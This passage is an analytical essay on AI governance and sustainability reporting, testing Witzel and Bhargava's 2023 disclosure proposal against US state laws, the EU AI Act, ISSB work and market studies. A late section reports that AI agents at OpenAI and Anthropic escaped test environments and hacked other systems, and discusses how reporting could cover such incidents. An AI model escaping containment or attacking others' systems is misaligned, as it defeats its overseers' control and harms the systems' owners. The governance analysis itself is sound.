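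The duty produces no public report, and courts examine the board's conduct only after something has gone wrong. Witzel and Bhargava's questions would work earlier. They could also make the duty easier to enforce, because if a company truthfully reported that nobody on its board oversees AI, future plaintiffs could use that report as evidence.

Some companies have added a body that deals only with AI. Alphinity and CSIRO report that Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI must review any system that meets the company's definition of a sensitive use. Other companies appoint outsiders to an ethics board. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the main design choices, including the board's responsibilities, its members and whether its decisions bind the company.

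It matters most whether an ethics board's decisions bind the company. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for a Taser-armed drone after most of its advisory ethics board had voted against even a limited trial. Nine members resigned, and the publicity led Axon to pause the project. Unlike an annual report, an ethics board can review a product before its release, but outsiders may never learn what the board advised.

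ISO 42001, from which Witzel and Bhargava borrow their statement of context, is a fuller system than theirs. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the final text in December 2023, four months after the paper. Under the standard, a company examines its context, its leaders adopt a policy, and staff assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society. The company then selects controls, compares them with a list in the standard and justifies leaving out any on that list. It audits itself, and its managers review the results and correct any failures.

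A company can follow ISO 42001 privately or pay an independent body to certify that it does. Certification gives outsiders some assurance, though most of the paperwork stays inside the company. Witzel and Bhargava's scheme leaves such assurance optional. The certificate covers how the company manages AI and does not guarantee any particular system. A certified manufacturer could still have résumé-screening software that passes too few women, provided it had followed its procedures for finding and handling such faults.

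### Duties on frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, face stricter rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

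California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including when a large developer breaks its own published framework. Under Witzel and Bhargava's scheme, a company that misses its own AI target only has to disclose that it did. SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents even if investors would not care about them. It covers loss of control over a model, which Witzel and Bhargava's sample questions do not mention.

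New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and that a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum fine would be about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

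Neither law requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day as New York's law, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028, so until then the public will depend largely on what developers say about themselves.

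A federal agreement could bring in auditors sooner. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know which standards the auditors will apply.

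These rules apply to very few companies. A bank or manufacturer that buys its AI has no obligations under them, however badly it uses it. Witzel and Bhargava's scheme would cover such a company if the risk were material.

### The fate of AIDA and the EU AI Act

Two broader laws were pending when Witzel and Bhargava wrote. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27, would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias, and to publish plain-language descriptions of the systems. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to $25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever was greater. The bill died in January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session, so the duties that NuEnergy.ai had been preparing to help Canadian companies meet never took effect.

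The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. Developers of general-purpose models have had obligations since August 2025. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce these obligations. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even €15 million is many times what New York can impose for a first violation.

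The Act also applies to ordinary companies that use AI. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, and an employer that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it and must tell workers' representatives before introducing it. These duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them until December 2027 at the latest.

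## Where the proposals part, and what the evidence shows

Sætra, Driver and others would require a company that harms people with AI to report the harm even if the company loses no money by it. Witzel and Bhargava would not, and they also expect more from disclosure and from the ISSB than the evidence so far supports.

### Harm that costs the company nothing

The people who label data for AI developers are a real counterpart to the supermarket's part-time staff. The European asset manager Amundi notes reports of pay below US$2 an hour for some of this work in low-cost countries (*The Social Dimensions of Responsible AI Deployment*, 2026). Developers often hire an outsourcing firm, which may hire through an online platform. Many of the workers count as independent contractors, with no right to a minimum wage or sick pay. Low pay saves the developer money, and under financial materiality the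 developer must report the low pay only if strikes, lawsuits or bad publicity could cost enough to influence investors.

Huw Roberts finds similar harms elsewhere in the AI supply chain, including environmental damage and data exploitation, and argues that AI audits and certificates should cover them. The Global Reporting Initiative, a rival standard-setter, published a briefing paper in December on why reporting needs both tests of materiality, according to Sustainability Online's *GRI calls for 'seamless' global sustainability reporting system* (2026).

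Witzel and Bhargava accept the limit and suggest two ways to widen the test later. The first would add costs that a company pushes onto the rest of the economy. Suppose a software firm saves $5 million by skipping checks on an AI product, its customers lose $40 million, and its contracts protect it from their claims. A fund that owns 1 per cent of every company involved gains $50,000 and loses $400,000. The fund would want to know about the loss, even though the software firm's own accounts look better. But this step would still miss the data labellers, because their losses don't appear in any company's accounts. Only the second step, disclosure for people other than investors, would cover them, and Witzel and Bhargava set no date or condition for it.

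Data cannot settle the moral part of this dispute, but Witzel and Bhargava also rely on a prediction that "pre-financial" risks eventually affect a company's finances. Researchers could test it by taking several hundred documented cases of harm from AI and counting how many cost the company responsible a significant sum within about five years. If nearly all did, the investor test would exclude few of these harms.

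### The fall in Google's share price

Witzel and Bhargava's main evidence that AI risk is financially material is a fall in Google's share price in February 2023. They write that the shares fell nine per cent in a day, a loss of $100 billion, after Google's new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error. They call the market's response "the literal embodiment of the materiality of AI-related risk".

The $100 billion figure is right, but the 9 per cent figure needs correcting. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, a Reuters report by Coulter and Bensinger, gives 9 per cent as the largest fall during trading in the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent. A Zee Business headline gives a slightly smaller figure: *Google shares crash nearly 8% after AI chatbot Bard gives wrong answer*.

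The cause of the $100 billion loss is less certain than its size. Bard had credited the James Webb space telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope took. That mistake would not have led to a lawsuit or fine of anywhere near that much. Investors had a better reason to sell. A day earlier, as BusinessLive (2023) reported, Microsoft had announced that a version of Bing with ChatGPT functions was already open to the public. Google's presentation gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of its search engine. Microsoft's shares rose 3 per cent on its AI plans, according to The Conversation's *Google's search business doesn't have to be killed by AI chatbots*, and people were asking whether Google would decline as Kodak had.

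The episode mostly shows that investors feared Google was losing a race. It may even count against relying on investors. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, told reporters that Google's scramble to catch up had led to a rushed announcement and the wrong answer. If Luria was right, a share price that falls when a company seems slow gives it one more reason to release AI before it is ready.

Investors also reacted badly when companies lost access to AI. After Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, Jeremy Bertomeu and three co-authors compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 per cent, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*.

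A fair test of the Bard argument would need many AI failures in weeks when no competitor launched anything.

### What investors priced after ChatGPT

Ceccarelli and Wang's newer study, *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (2026), gives Witzel and Bhargava much stronger support. They examined the shares of listed American companies around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They left out technology firms, so the sample consists mainly of companies that use AI. They sorted the companies by their pre-release ESG scores from MSCI, a ratings provider, and measured how far each share's price movement differed from what the overall market's movement would predict, from one trading day before the release to ten days after.

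The worst-scoring fifth of companies lost 2.9 per cent on this measure, and the best-scoring fifth gained about 1 per cent. After controls for industry, size, debt and profitability, the worst group still did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle group, while differences among the better groups were small. The penalty for a poor score was much larger at companies with high exposure to AI. This penalty came from the social part of the score, especially privacy and data security.

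Ceccarelli and Wang explain the pattern with a model in which AI occasionally causes a sudden loss. The probability of a loss is

p = p₀ + ηz(1 − s)²

where p₀ is the risk without AI, z is how heavily the company uses AI, s is how well it manages social risks, and η is how strongly AI use raises the risk at a badly managed company. Both z and s run from 0 to 1. Suppose p₀ is 1 per cent, η is 8 per cent and a company uses AI as heavily as possible. If its management scores 0.2, the probability of a loss is 6.1 per cent. Raising the score to 0.5 cuts this to 3 per cent, and raising it again to 0.8 cuts it only to 1.3 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from fixing the worst management, which matches the share prices. The model also makes each loss larger at a badly managed company.

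Option prices fit this account. Insurance against a very large fall in share price became relatively more expensive for companies with poor scores, while analysts did not revise their earnings forecasts differently based on scores. Investors seem to have feared rare disasters more than lower profits in an ordinary year.

The study supports the claim that managing AI's social risks matters to investors, but it does not test AI reporting. The investors told companies apart without any of the disclosures that Witzel and Bhargava propose. The model also covers only losses to the company itself, such as fines, legal liability and damage to its reputation. In the supermarket example, both the loss and the penalty would be zero.

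The later returns are harder to interpret. Among companies highly exposed to AI, a portfolio that bought the worst scorers and bet against the best returned about 55 per cent between January 2023 and December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang see this as the extra return that investors demand for bearing the risk. But the profit could also have come from investors overreacting in December 2022 and later changing their minds. Two years is a short time for distinguishing between these explanations, particularly when the disasters are supposed to be rare.

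### Whether disclosure changes conduct

Witzel and Bhargava expect reporting to make companies more disciplined. A sceptic would expect companies to publish bland reports and carry on as before, much as Sætra found at Google and Microsoft.

The best evidence for Witzel and Bhargava's proposal comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the US securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law mainly changed where investors would see them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not have to report, and found that the requirement reduced citations for safety violations by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent.

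This is close to what Witzel and Bhargava hope for, since a report meant for investors made workers safer. But government inspectors issue the citations, and an injury means much the same at every mine. In an AI report, the company would choose, define and calculate the measures itself. The mining result is a good argument for compulsory, uniform figures that outsiders can check, which the 2023 scheme lacks.

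Companies disclose little about how they govern AI when they are not required to. Amundi cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study in which nearly 90 per cent of companies had not publicly committed to a named framework for governing AI. Only 13 per cent disclosed a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 2.3 per cent had a dedicated way to complain about AI. Of 200 large technology companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance looked at, 76 (38 per cent) had published AI principles, but only 24 explained how they governed AI internally. None showed that it had comprehensively assessed how its AI affects human rights.

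The fall from 76 companies to 24 supports Witzel and Bhargava's impression that companies adopt principles more readily than procedures. But some companies may have unpublished procedures, just as most companies with an AI policy in Alphinity and CSIRO's sample had not published it.

Even full disclosure might leave investors unsure which companies are well run. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared ESG ratings from six agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. More than half of the divergence arose because agencies measured the same thing in different ways. One might judge a company's treatment of its workers by staff turnover, and another by lawsuits. If each company also chose its own measure of fairness in AI, the ratings could diverge further.

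The ratings still have some value. Ceccarelli and Wang got similar results with scores from two other agencies. They also found that companies with higher MSCI scores before ChatGPT's release were less likely to suffer cyber attacks and data breaches in 2023 and 2024.

A direct test would require a country to make AI disclosure compulsory for companies above a certain size. Researchers could then compare firms just above the threshold with firms just below it, using court rulings or regulators' findings of discrimination. Companies' own reports would be a poor measure, because a firm that starts looking for faults will find more of them.

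### What the ISSB has decided

When the ISSB began revising the SASB Standards in 2024, it put 12 industries first and left out software. The 12 include mining and processed foods, and BDO's *ISSB publishes Exposure Draft proposing amendments to three SASB Standards* (2026) lists agricultural products, meat and dairy, and electric utilities among them. But on 22 July 2026 all 12 ISSB members voted to revise the six standards for technology and communications next, including the software standard, in which Witzel and Bhargava found no questions about AI.

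The ISSB's staff had offered three options in *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (2026). The first was to revise the technology standards thoroughly, partly because of the spread of AI in the sector's products and operations. The second was to review one or more subjects, possibly including AI, across all 77 industries. The third was to review every industry's description and list of topics, but not the metrics.

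The review by subject is closest to what Witzel and Bhargava wanted. The staff advised against it because gathering good evidence from so many industries at once would be slow and expensive, and some countries had struggled to comment on earlier changes of that kind. The staff thought work on technology could inform later updates for other industries. Until then, the industry standard for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans will contain no new questions about AI.

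The technology standards will also take time. The ISSB chose its first 12 industries in July 2024, published most of the proposed changes a year later, and was still working on them in October 2026. At that pace, the final technology standards would not appear before late 2028.

At its October meeting, the ISSB discussed how the SASB Standards relate to IFRS S1 and took no decision on AI. Two of its tentative decisions could affect AI reporting. One would let companies using the SASB Standards withhold commercially sensitive information about an opportunity, subject to conditions. The other would let them rely on the information available to them "without undue cost or effort". This would help an employer whose software supplier refuses to explain how it trained a model, but it would give the employer less reason to press for an explanation.

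AI could also enter the standards through the ISSB's project on human capital. ISSB staff consider AI's effects on the workforce particularly relevant to technology companies. But the project was still at the research stage at the end of May, according to the IFRS Foundation's *ISSB technical activities* (2026). The ISSB's work on nature-related disclosures is further ahead, with a draft open for comment by late October, according to *SR News* (2026) from ISCA, Singapore's accountancy institute.

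The better opportunity is the ISSB's next consultation on its priorities. In July 2025 the ISSB decided to begin the process in late 2026 and seek public views in 2027. Its next work plan would start in 2028. If the 2027 consultation document proposes a project on AI for all industries, the main recommendation Witzel and Bhargava made five years earlier will have a real chance of being adopted.

### The retreat from ESG

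Witzel and Bhargava compared the new global standards to a train leaving the station and wanted AI included in them. Since then, regulators or lawmakers in the United States, the EU, Brazil and Canada have slowed the standards' progress. TriplePundit reported in October that support for the ISSB's standards was still growing, but only slowly.

The retreat matters most for technology. According to the ISSB staff, the sector makes up 38 per cent of the value of the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies around the world. Twenty companies account for 74 per cent of the sector, or about 28 per cent of the index. Sixteen of them are in the United States, which has not adopted the standards.

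The ISSB is therefore preparing to cover AI in its standards for an industry whose largest companies mostly won't have to apply them in their home countries. Banks and manufacturers in some countries must apply the ISSB's standards, but the ones for their industries will contain no new AI topics. Witzel and Bhargava could reply that investors can demand the information without a law, and the ISSB's investor advisers named technology as a priority. But investors in large technology companies have been free to ask for years and, by the World Benchmarking Alliance's count, have obtained little.

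### Agents that left their test environments

Witzel and Bhargava treated the AI of 2023 as a tool and did not expect it to escape human control. They reasoned that developers could, at least in theory, control the data that went into it.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month.

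These incidents undermine the assumption about control, but Witzel and Bhargava could reasonably answer that they saw poor management as the main danger, and that keeping an agent inside its test environment is a job for management. Their questions about who oversees AI, what skills those people have and how responsibility reaches each project are all worth asking a frontier developer.

Annual reporting is too slow for such incidents. If an agent broke out on 10 January and the developer published its annual report in March of the next year, investors would read about it 14 months later, long after California's 15-day deadline for incident reports. The models also change between reports. Amundi cites an OECD analysis of updates from 143 major AI providers, in which more than 60 per cent of the updates could increase systemic risk and just under 5 per cent focused on improving safety and security.

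The investor test is also a poor fit. When an agent hacks someone else's system, the system's owner bears the first loss. The developer could judge the incident immaterial if it expected no large claim and no loss of customers. It might even be right about its investors. Google's, for example, seem to have worried more about slowness than about error.

An annual report could still cover what an incident report leaves out, such as whether a developer's directors learn of every escape, who has the authority to stop a test, how much the company spends on containment, and whether executives lose pay after a failure. Several years of these reports would show whether the company was improving. Investors would need an outside check on them because developers have incentives to withhold important information, as Amundi notes, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

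A developer with no publicly traded shares may have no duty to publish a sustainability report, but some of its risk would still reach listed companies that invest in it or use its products. Microsoft, for example, is a significant shareholder in OpenAI. When OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Ceccarelli and Wang found that companies with low ESG scores again did worse than those with high scores, mainly among heavy users of AI. Investors apparently saw trouble at one developer as a risk to other firms. A bank that depends on a single developer's model could report that dependence, any incidents the developer has told it about, and how long it could operate without the model.
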